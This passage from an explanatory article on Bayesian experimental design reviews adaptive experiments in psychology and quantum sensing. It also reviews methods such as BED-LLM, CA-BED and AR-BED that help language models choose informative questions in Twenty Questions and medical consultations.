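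The protection ends if the second model is wrong too, which Rainforth and colleagues consider just as unavoidable as an error in the first. The choice of data then affects how misleading the analysis is, and can also affect which model an analyst selects and whether checks reveal a fault. Many users do not apply Bayes' rule at all. In machine learning, people often train a network by minimising its average error on the selected examples, as if those examples were a representative sample.

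More information can make such an analysis worse. Suppose the laboratory gets a mixed test wrong 20% of the time, but the analyst believes the error rate is 1%. Before the test, the analyst gives each pair of wells a probability of 0.5 of containing the bad one, so the logarithmic penalty is 1 bit. After the test, the analyst gives the reported pair a probability of 0.99, and the average penalty rises to 0.8 × 0.014 + 0.2 × 6.64 = 1.34 bits. An analyst who knew the true error rate would have reduced the average penalty from 1 bit to 0.72.

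*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows when a more informative experiment can harm someone who uses a fixed rule to turn evidence into actions. An experiment that ranks higher in Blackwell's sense is guaranteed not to hurt them if and only if the rule's expected loss, calculated under the correct posterior, is a concave function of that posterior. Someone who always takes the best action satisfies this condition, but the overconfident analyst does not. When the condition fails, no standard Bayesian design criterion, whatever its loss function, ranks all experiments by how well they serve that person.

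Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, reach a similar conclusion about experimenters who analyse their own data with a wrong model. They show that the designs ranked as most informative can amplify bias and lead to confident errors. They defend the expected generalized information gain, a measure introduced by Catanach and Das, which can be negative because it counts information lost relative to the true process. Measured by the logarithmic penalty, the overconfident analyst loses 0.34 bits, although the analyst's own model predicts a gain of 0.92. Computing the generalized measure requires knowing the true process, so in practice the experimenter has to specify a class of models that contains that process and see how the result varies across the class.

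## What has the criterion achieved in real experiments?

Most of the comparisons so far were simulations. The clearest tests on people and devices come from psychology and quantum sensing, where each measurement is quick and noisy and a computer can easily choose the next one.

### Questions about money

Daniel Cavagnaro, Jay Myung, Mark Pitt and colleagues brought the greedy loop into psychology under the name adaptive design optimisation. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) used it to estimate the rate k at which participants discount future rewards. Under the usual hyperbolic model, a reward A that arrives after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD) today. The method chose the delay and the smaller sum on offer now. The study tested it against a staircase method, which raises or lowers the immediate sum by a fixed rule after each answer.

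Students and patients took each test twice per visit, answering 42 questions each time. Ahn and colleagues measured how well each person's two results agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last two columns of the table give the posterior standard deviation of log k.

| Participants | Questions to reach agreement of 0.9: adaptive | Staircase | Best agreement: adaptive | Staircase | Uncertainty in log k: adaptive | Staircase |
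|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | 7 | not within 42 | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.122 | 0.413 |
| The same students, a month later | 6 | 39 | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.098 | 0.537 |
| 35 patients with a substance use disorder | 11 | 27 | 0.973 | 0.892 | 0.073 | 0.371 |

An uncertainty of 0.122 in log k means the rate is known to within about 13%, while an uncertainty of 0.413 means it is known to within about 50%. The adaptive test also worked well with 808 online workers, reaching an agreement of 0.9 after 11 questions, but these workers did not take the staircase test.

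The staircase figures conflict slightly. Its best agreement was 0.903 in a group where it supposedly never reached 0.9, and 0.892 in a group where it supposedly did. Its agreement is evidently close to 0.9, so the question counts are sensitive to the exact threshold. The adaptive method still saves questions at a lower threshold. To reach an agreement of 0.8, the students needed 2 or 3 adaptive questions, compared with 24 or 33 staircase questions.

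The extra precision matters less when the tests are further apart. When Ahn and colleagues compared the same students' results a month apart, agreement levelled off at around 0.8 for the adaptive test and somewhat lower for the staircase. Choosing better questions cannot remove real changes in a person's patience between visits.

Some researchers already use such methods as ordinary tools. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, a 2019 study, measured how people discounted money, food and music downloads when fed and when hungry. A Bayesian adaptive procedure by Benjamin Vincent and Tom Rainforth chose the 35 questions in each task.

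### A quiz that adapts to the participant

Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, built a general system for adaptive online experiments. In one live test with 200 people, it estimated each person's knowledge of a subject by choosing trivia questions one at a time from a pool of 15. The probability of a correct answer rose with the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The system had no difficulty ratings at the start and estimated them from earlier participants' answers. It stopped when every remaining question had an EIG below 0.04 nats, so another answer was expected to narrow the estimate of ability by less than about 4%.

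Participants answered 9.9 questions on average, 34% fewer than the full 15. The live test could not show what the missing answers would have added, so Gautheron and colleagues checked accuracy by replaying the procedure on the answers of real people who had completed all 15 questions. The adaptive version used 9.6 questions and gained 0.76 nats of information about each person, against 0.79 for the full quiz. This left the uncertainty at 47% of its starting value instead of 45%. Asking the same number of randomly chosen questions gained less information.

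In their other live experiment, the same 200 people each answered five questions, and the goal was to find the question that best separates participants with and without a college education. The system chose questions by EIG plus a reward for promising questions, so the experiment did not test EIG alone. In 300 simulated runs on recorded human answers, the system identified the best question up to three times as often as asking all questions equally often did. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is best, was competitive. The system's results depended on the weight given to the reward.

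### Sensors made of diamond

A nitrogen-vacancy centre is a flaw in a diamond where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. It glows red under green laser light, and its brightness depends on the spin of an electron in the flaw, which responds to magnetic fields. A physicist can measure a field by varying the frequency of a microwave signal until the brightness dips. The conventional method sweeps through a fixed list of frequencies.

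Sergey Dushenko, Kapildeb Ambal and Robert McMichael replaced the sweep in 2020 with a greedy Bayesian choice of each frequency. The conference abstract *NV- center magnetometry using Bayesian inference and sequential experiment design* reports a 45-fold speedup on real measurements. *Sequential Bayesian experiment design for adaptive Ramsey sequence measurements* (2021) describes the earlier gains for this type of measurement more loosely, as an order of magnitude, and attributes their size to the fact that most of a sweep covers flat background, which gives little information about where the dip is. If only 3 frequencies in 100 fall on the dip, an instrument that finds them quickly can skip most of the sweep.

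The 2021 paper simulated a different measurement, the Ramsey sequence. Two microwave pulses separated by a delay produce a signal that oscillates with the delay, at a frequency set by the field. Here most delays provide some information. The adaptive method still beat random delays and a tuned rule of thumb, with gains the paper calls "significant, but modest".

Kelley and McMichael (2025), in *Weighing unequal parameter importance and measurement expense in adaptive quantum sensing*, ran the Ramsey measurement and a Rabi measurement, which calibrates the microwave pulses, on a real diamond. Both measurements estimated a frequency, and the design was the delay for Ramsey and the pulse length for Rabi. The researchers compared settings chosen by EIG with random settings, using five runs for each method. They approximated EIG with the signal-to-noise formula given earlier for the spring. The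 table shows the average final uncertainty.

| Rule for choosing settings | Rabi, after 3 minutes (MHz) | Ramsey, after 20 minutes (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.061 | 0.0203 |
| EIG about all the unknowns | 0.035 | 0.0086 |
| EIG about the frequency alone | 0.030 | 0.0060 |
| EIG about the frequency, divided by the cost of the setting | 0.022 | 0.0046 |

In the Ramsey measurement, ordinary EIG cut the uncertainty by a factor of 2.4 compared with random settings. Ignoring the nuisance parameters and accounting for time raised the factor to 4.4. Uncertainty eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so random settings might need about 19 times as long, or more than six hours, to match 20 minutes of the best method.

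Accounting for time helped because changing the pulse length in the Rabi measurement meant reprogramming a pulse generator, which took 220 milliseconds, while calculating the next setting took less than 1 millisecond. The rule that accounted for time therefore often repeated a setting, and fitted about twice as many rounds of measurement into the same period.

Experiments on superconducting qubits, the building blocks of one type of quantum computer, have also made large savings without EIG. In one example in *Real-time adaptive tracking of fluctuating relaxation rates in superconducting qubits* (2025), a controller took about 11 milliseconds to estimate how fast a real qubit loses its energy, compared with about one second for a non-adaptive measurement. It set each waiting time from its latest estimate of the decay time. *Efficient Qubit Calibration by Binary-Search Hamiltonian Tracking*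 (2025) reports tracking a real qubit's frequency with six measurements at a time, chosen to minimise the expected variance. That rule and EIG choose the same measurements when the posterior is normal and its width does not depend on the outcome. These results are evidence for fast Bayesian updating more than for any particular criterion.

### Reactors and motors in simulation

Much of the evidence for learned design policies still comes from simulation. Strouwen and Micluța-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, trained DAD-type policies on models of physical systems. One was a bioreactor, a tank in which microbes feed on a nutrient. The policy chose the feed rate for each of 14 hours in order to estimate two constants that govern the microbes' growth.

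| Design | Error in maximum growth rate (×10³) | Error in the other growth constant (×10³) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive policy | 3.1 | 24.9 |
| Best fixed schedule, by a Bayesian D-optimal criterion | 4.4 | 34.3 |
| Best fixed schedule, by the contrastive bound | 5.6 | 41.5 |

Across 5,000 simulated runs, the adaptive policy's errors were about 30% lower than those of the better fixed schedule. If errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, running the fixed experiment twice would reduce them by about the same amount. In 10 of the runs, a misleading early reading made the policy stop feeding the tank, and the estimates were poor. Strouwen and Micluța-Câmpeanu say that longer training removes this fault.

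A simulated electric motor needed a new voltage every 10 milliseconds. The trained policy chose each one in 24 microseconds. Recalculating a D-optimal design at each step took a median of 7.4 milliseconds and exceeded the 10-millisecond limit in the later steps. The policy also had lower errors over 500 runs. Nobody has yet run these policies on a physical reactor or motor. Each is tied to one prior, and training took hours of GPU time on a supercomputer.

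### When a fixed plan is good enough

Adapting has limited room to help in dose-response assays. The Minnesota laboratory's drug test on mice has six equally spaced doses. If the steepness of the curve is known and the doses, centred on the LD50, run from one that kills 8% of mice to one that kills 92%, the average Fisher information per mouse is 61% of what it would be if every mouse received exactly the LD50. Even a perfect adaptive plan could therefore use at most 39% fewer mice. If the 54 earlier studies let the laboratory narrow the range to doses that kill between 18% and 82%, the fixed plan's figure rises from 61% to 80%.

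The fixed plan also takes one week. An adaptive plan with six rounds takes six weeks, and if it settles on a single dose it can't check the assumed steepness. Better fixed plans are therefore attractive for assays like these. Schürmeyer, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Design of optimal concentrations for in vitro cytotoxicity experiments*, apply D-optimal and Bayesian optimal designs to tests of how toxic a substance is to cells. *Simple, robust and near optimal designs* (2026) gives fixed sets of doses for the same kind of curve, with the share of observations for each dose.

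Prior knowledge can make adapting unnecessary too. A physicist who already knows the approximate field and how quickly the diamond's signal fades can hold a Ramsey measurement at a single sensitive delay. Kelley and McMichael acknowledge that this can reach the best sensitivity, but only within a narrow range of fields. Their adaptive method reaches that sensitivity without the prior knowledge. Fixed designs also came close to the best policies on five of the eight simulated problems in the Oxford benchmark.

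### Why few experimenters use it

Rainforth and colleagues consider computation historically the most significant barrier to using EIG, and it remains a barrier for some experiments. Tomar, Peddireddy and Aggarwal note in *SymQNet* (2026) that recalculating a design for a quantum device can take seconds. Three seconds of recalculation for each of 300 measurements would add 15 minutes of waiting. *Reducing Sensing Time through Offline Experimental Design for Nuclear Spin Detection* (2025) replaces EIG with a substitute that takes less computation because the posterior has too many dimensions. But in Kelley and McMichael's laboratory the calculation took less time than any other step, and the quiz ran live with approximate methods. Computation alone can't explain why laboratories with simple models do not use EIG.

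Software has been another obstacle. Gautheron and colleagues found that tools were scattered across subfields and often worked only with particular models, and that tools for adaptive testing had little overlap with those for choosing treatments. The software is improving. Their own system combines Pyro, a general language for probability models, with a package for online experiments. McMichael, Dushenko and Blakley, in *Sequential Bayesian experimental design for everyday measurements*, present a free Python package that can work with a laboratory's existing instrument software. *Model-aware reinforcement learning for high-performance Bayesian experimental design in quantum metrology* offers another package, for quantum sensors.

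No package can supply a trustworthy model, however. Adam Foster, who led the work on DAD, said on the podcast Learning Bayesian Statistics (April 2026) that he would not recommend the method to someone who has no model they are willing to commit to, or whose model gives only single predictions with no uncertainty. Most current models of protein motion, Foster's own field, give no uncertainty. The experiments in that field are also hard to describe as a list of designs, because they differ in cost and allow shortcuts that the model doesn't represent. *Identifying Bayesian optimal experiments for uncertain biochemical pathway models*, a 2024 simulation study, avoids that difficulty by assuming that every candidate measurement is equally easy to make.

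Even a simple model can be set up wrongly. Ahn and colleagues set an upper limit on the discount rate that was too low for some patients. They noticed the error because some estimates had reached the limit, and they raised it tenfold after recruiting 15 patients.

In A/B testing, a Bayesian design would use earlier tests to collect fewer observations on versions the company already understands. According to Foster, some testers refuse to do this because something may have changed without their knowledge. They measure the old version again with a full sample, which is a reasonable precaution against an outdated prior.

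Regulation and hostility to Bayesian statistics seem to matter less now. Late guidance on adaptive trials may have slowed uptake in medicine, but it does not apply to physics or most psychology, where uptake is also modest. Foster recalls a strongly anti-Bayesian culture in Cambridge's statistics department around 2015, but thinks few such groups remain. Fairness is a separate concern in many tests that affect the people who take them. An adaptive quiz that estimates question difficulty as it goes is likely to give later participants more accurate results than earlier ones. Gautheron and colleagues suggest calibrating the questions beforehand when the results have consequences for participants.

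The savings may also be too small to justify the work. In the live quiz, 200 people skipped about 1,000 questions. At ten seconds each, that saved them less than three hours in total. Foster advises collecting random data if it is cheap and informative enough, and considering careful design when each experiment is expensive. But many expensive experiments run in parallel or take months, which leaves little opportunity to adapt.

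These explanations rest on the accounts of a few practitioners, and uptake is hard to measure because researchers in different fields keep reinventing the method under other names. Foster says that sensor placement is already quite advanced. In protein science, *Autonomous adaptive optimization of NMR experimental conditions* (2025) uses EIG to choose the settings of a magnetic resonance instrument, but describes such applications as still few. Overton, Rubio and colleagues write in *Adaptive, symmetry-informed Bayesian metrology for precise quantum technology measurements* (2026) that researchers in quantum sensing have overlooked the thorough optimisation of measurement procedures. Foster named "application" as the field's most underexplored direction and called for statisticians to work with people who run experiments.

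## Can language models use it to choose their questions?

A doctor who questions a patient is choosing experiments. The target is the patient's condition, the design is a question, and the outcome is the answer. A program that questions a customer to find out what they want is also choosing experiments. Researchers usually test such programs on Twenty Questions, a game in which the player tries to identify a hidden animal, person or object by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions.

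Large language models can play this game but tend to ask poor questions. EIG could be used to pick better ones, but calculating it requires a prior and a likelihood. A language model only gives probabilities for the next piece of text, so researchers have to build the prior and likelihood from those.

### Two models from one network

Suppose the hidden animal is either a dog or an eagle, and the question is "Can it fly?" We could ask a language model to name the animal, then ask how it would answer the question for each animal. If it names each animal half the time and always answers correctly, the question has an EIG of 1 bit.

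We could also ask the model to predict the answer first and then name the animal. It might predict "yes" 30% of the time, and then name the eagle 80% of the time after a "yes" and 10% after a "no". The EIG is now 0.35 bits, and the probability of an eagle before any answer is 31% instead of 50%. The two orders would agree if the model's probabilities followed Bayes' rule, but nothing guarantees that they do.

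Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) argue in *BED-LLM* for the order that takes the more detailed probabilities over the simpler set of possibilities, whether answers or targets. A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so its entropy is easy to calculate. A description of someone's taste in films can have thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability, and the entropy of the wording is a poor measure of uncertainty about the taste. They therefore take the likelihood of each answer from the model and build the prior separately. The other order could be better if the target came from a short list and the answers were free text.

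### One turn of BED-LLM

In Twenty Questions, their method, BED-LLM, repeats five steps:

1. Prompt the language model for about 15 varied hypotheses that fit the conversation so far.
2. Check each one against every earlier question. If the model gives the answer actually received a probability below 0.2 under that hypothesis, discard the hypothesis. Keep the survivors from the previous turn, and give all remaining hypotheses equal probability.
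3. Prompt the model for 15 questions that would divide the survivors evenly.
4. Estimate the EIG of each question from the model's answer probabilities under each hypothesis, using the formula for outcomes that can be listed.
5. Ask the question with the highest EIG and add the answer to the history.

The second step is there because language models don't reliably take earlier answers into account. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male, but its list of 15 names still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The model's probabilities are also too concentrated to serve as a prior. *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) shows 200 independent guesses at a person known for contributions to the arts but not to science. They included only six different names, and 93 of the guesses were Vincent van Gogh.

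Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with made-up figures for a game in which the person is known to be a man born in the 20th century.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy left once the person is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
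| Was this person born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that picks the question with the least predictable answer would rate the music question almost as highly as the first one, even though the music question, like the coin toss in the town's table, reveals almost nothing.

### Results with six language models

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 targets in each of three categories. A second copy of each model answered its questions. The table gives the percentage of games won, averaged over the six models.

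| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a question directly | 36 | 28 | 27 |
| Let it reason in writing first | 44 | 41 | 34 |
| Let it pick from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 33 | 29 | 18 |
| BED-LLM with the order reversed (answer, then hypothesis) | 61 | 39 | 28 |
| Least predictable answer | 76 | 55 | 42 |
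| BED-LLM | 86 | 74 | 52 |

BED-LLM beat the least-predictable-answer rule for every model in every category. Both methods use the same probabilities, so computing the full EIG needs no extra calls to the model. Without the check against earlier answers, BED-LLM did no better than asking directly, so the check matters as much as the criterion. BED-LLM's advantage also held when a different language model answered the questions.

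The second test was to learn a person's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions. The researchers had a language model turn 200 real users' ratings into written profiles. Another model then answered as each user and scored ten recommended films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct questioning, most clearly when the questions and answers came from different models, but the gains were smaller than in Twenty Questions. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than direct questioning, since a question unrelated to films, such as one about ice cream, can have an unpredictable answer.

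### When the check removes the right answer

The cut-off in BED-LLM can fail in the same way as the town's belief in an error-free laboratory. Suppose the hidden animal is a platypus and the answer to "Is it venomous?" is "yes", because males are venomous. If the questioning model gives "yes" a probability of only 0.15 for a platypus, the check removes the platypus, and will remove it again from any later list that includes it, whatever the other answers are.

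Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, instead limit how much one answer can count against a hypothesis. They start with a fixed list of hypotheses and ask the language model for the probability P of each answer under each hypothesis. They then replace P with 0.7P + 0.3 before applying Bayes' rule. A hypothesis that seems to rule out the answer keeps 30% of its weight relative to one that fits perfectly, so two later answers that favour it as strongly are enough to put it ahead.

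CA-BED also plans further ahead, looking two steps beyond the current question. It builds a tree of possible conversations, with three candidate questions at each point and a branch for each answer. It then scores the questions by dynamic programming, working backward from the ends of the tree.

In Twenty Questions with 111 possible targets, CA-BED won 83% of games and direct questioning won 58%. Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier tree method that deletes hypotheses outright, won 60%. It won 90% once Arnould and colleagues softened it to treat answers as fallible, as CA-BED does, and let it stop at 80% confidence. Most of the gain in this game therefore came from treating answers as fallible. On murder mysteries with five suspects, CA-BED found the culprit in 46% of cases, the softened Uncertainty of Thoughts in 33%, and direct questioning in 28%. Both tree methods look two steps ahead,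 so these tests don't measure what the planning adds.

### Training the questions in

All this calculation makes BED-LLM slow. With one large model, it took about two and a half hours to play 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes for direct questioning. The alternative is to do the calculation once, during training, as with the design policies described earlier.

In July 2026, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues published such a method, ASIG, in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They trained two small language models with reinforcement learning on 1,000 targets in 20 categories. Each model made eight attempts from each starting point, and training made the better-than-average attempts more probable. The reward combined the EIG of the next question with points for naming the target within three questions. As in BED-LLM, the model being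 trained supplied its own hypotheses and answer probabilities. The table shows the percentage of games won in two categories left out of training.

| Model size (parameters) | Category | Before training | After training | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 billion | Plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | Animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14 billion | Plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

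The trained models played 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. The comparison of scores is less certain, because Hartmann and colleagues used their own version of BED-LLM. Choudhury and colleagues had reported 63% on animals with a different 8-billion-parameter model. Hartmann and colleagues have not yet separated the effect of the EIG reward from the effect of the points for winning.

### AR-BED and an outside yardstick

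If a model's own probabilities define the reward, training changes both the questions and how they are scored. A weak model's scores may also be unreliable from the start. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (October 2026), Kriz, Berthon and colleagues present AR-BED, a method that takes both the prior and the likelihood from outside the model being trained.

The prior gives equal probability to each of 200 animals on a fixed list. For each proposed question, a larger model, GPT-5, gives the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal. The posterior is proportional to the product of these probabilities for the answers given so far. The reward is the question's EIG on this list, which can be calculated exactly because there are only 200 animals and three answers. The model in training, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, writes out its reasoning before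 each question, and the reward applies to both the reasoning and the question. After training, it plays without the list or GPT-5.

AR-BED won more games than the untrained model on animals it had not seen in training, and on plants, celebrities and countries, which were not in its training at all. It won 43% of animal games and 41% of plant games. Written reasoning helped only in combination with training. Without training, it lowered the share of games won in every category. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning did better than the untrained model on animals but worse on plants.

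AR-BED also beat BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories, though it tied with ASIG on celebrities when ASIG was allowed to reason. AR-BED played a game in 39 seconds, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM, and each of its training steps took about a third as long as ASIG's.

The quality of the prior mattered. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list of 100 mammals, "Is it a mammal?" had an EIG of zero, although it is a good question about animals in general. The model won 17% of animal games, compared with 41% after training on 100 varied animals. It did worse even when the hidden animal was a mammal. Extending the varied list to 200 animals barely changed the win rate on animals but raised it on plants from 28% to 41%.

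### Expected rewards and planning ahead

AR-BED rewards a question for its expected information gain, not the gain from the answer it received. Suppose the first question about a list of 200 equally likely animals is "Is it a dhole?" A yes gains ln 200, or 5.3 nats, and a no gains 0.005, so the expected gain is 0.03 nats. A question that halves the list always gains 0.69 nats. Training on realised gains would therefore sometimes give a bad question a large reward.

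Realised gains have a second flaw here. Only 100 of the 200 animals served as hidden targets in training, and Kriz and colleagues show that the average realised gain then includes a bonus for questions whose answers differ in frequency between those 100 animals and the rest. The model trained with expected rewards won 43% of animal games, against 34% for the one trained with realised rewards. It also did better on plants and countries, but it did worse on celebrities, winning 17% against 23%.

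Kriz and colleagues also tried rewards that include the gain from later questions. They first used an artificial task with the same structure as the two hidden bits. In each case, one of 32 diseases is present, and only one of three groups of tests works. The groups contain 24 tests in total, and a 25th test shows which group works but reveals nothing about the disease. A model trained on immediate gains skipped the 25th test, and after five tests, a Bayesian calculation on the results identified the disease in 30% of cases. A model trained to look two steps ahead learned to run the 25th test first, and the same calculation identified the disease in 75% of cases. Each figure comes from one training run.

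In Twenty Questions with animals, the benefit was much smaller. Training with a two-step reward raised the average gain over the next three questions by 0.012 nats per question, and a three-step reward raised it by 0.008. For comparison, AR-BED gains about 0.33 nats per question over a whole game. The greedy choice is hard to beat when there is usually a question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly, as in guessing a number.

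### Transfer to medical questions

Medi-Q is a benchmark that simulates a medical consultation. A language model plays the doctor, sees some of the patient's information, and has to find out more before somebody answers a multiple-choice question about the case. Hartmann and colleagues applied their Twenty Questions models to it directly. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger.

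Kriz and colleagues trained a model, separate from the one trained on animals, on a medical version of Twenty Questions in which the target is one of 50 diseases in dermatology, neurology or gastroenterology. This model then asked five questions per Medi-Q case, with GPT-5 playing the patient and a separate GPT-5 making the diagnosis.

| Cases | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
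| 95 skin cases with diagnoses not in the training list | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| 92 cases from other specialties | 84.8% | 90.2% |

The improvements were four more correct diagnoses in the first group and five in the second, so chance could explain part of them. The probability assigned to the correct diagnosis also rose in both groups, from 76% to 79% and from 73% to 78%. Starting accuracy was high because GPT-5 chose among four options and already had the initial information.

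### Are the probabilities beliefs?

The main doubt about all these methods is whether a probability elicited from a language model is a belief in the sense that Bayes' rule requires, so that the model's later outputs will be consistent with it. The probabilities depend on the wording of the prompt. Choudhury and colleagues normally ask the model how likely an answer is under a given hypothesis without showing it the conversation. The conversation should make no difference, because if the hypothesis is a specific animal, earlier answers don't affect whether that animal can swim. But when they included the conversation, BED-LLM won fewer games in 13 of 15 combinations of model and category, and its score on celebrities with one model fell from 84% to 70%.

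BED-LLM enforces consistency from outside the language model, and CA-BED goes further by keeping the beliefs as a table of numbers that only Bayes' rule can change. Neither method can correct a wrong answer probability. Rainforth argues that good uncertainty estimates for the answers are enough, even if those for the target are poor. That is plausible for answers to "Is it European?", but harder to accept for a patient's description of a symptom.

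AR-BED avoids the problem in training by taking its probabilities from GPT-5, though these are elicited too. Once training ends, the model has no explicit beliefs to check. Kriz and colleagues tested what it could infer by stopping games and having it predict facts about the hidden object from the conversation, choosing from four possible answers each time. The model trained on immediate gains was right 30% of the time after five questions and 44% after twenty. A third of the facts were deliberately unusual, and the 44% covers only games still unsolved. Still, the result suggests that a model can ask good questions without making good use of the answers.

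Arnould and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave transcripts of the murder mysteries to a stronger reasoning model. It named the culprit in 95% of the cases in which the original model had asked its questions directly, although the original model had solved only 28% of those cases itself. The stronger model solved only 43% from CA-BED's transcripts. Arnould and colleagues suggest that direct questioning includes explicit guesses, which the answers then confirm. Whatever the reason, the direct questions had already drawn out enough information to solve nearly every case, so a lack of better questions could not have been the main problem.

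In all these tests, a language model also gave the answers. The probabilities have not yet been tested with people, who misremember, misunderstand questions and change their minds.
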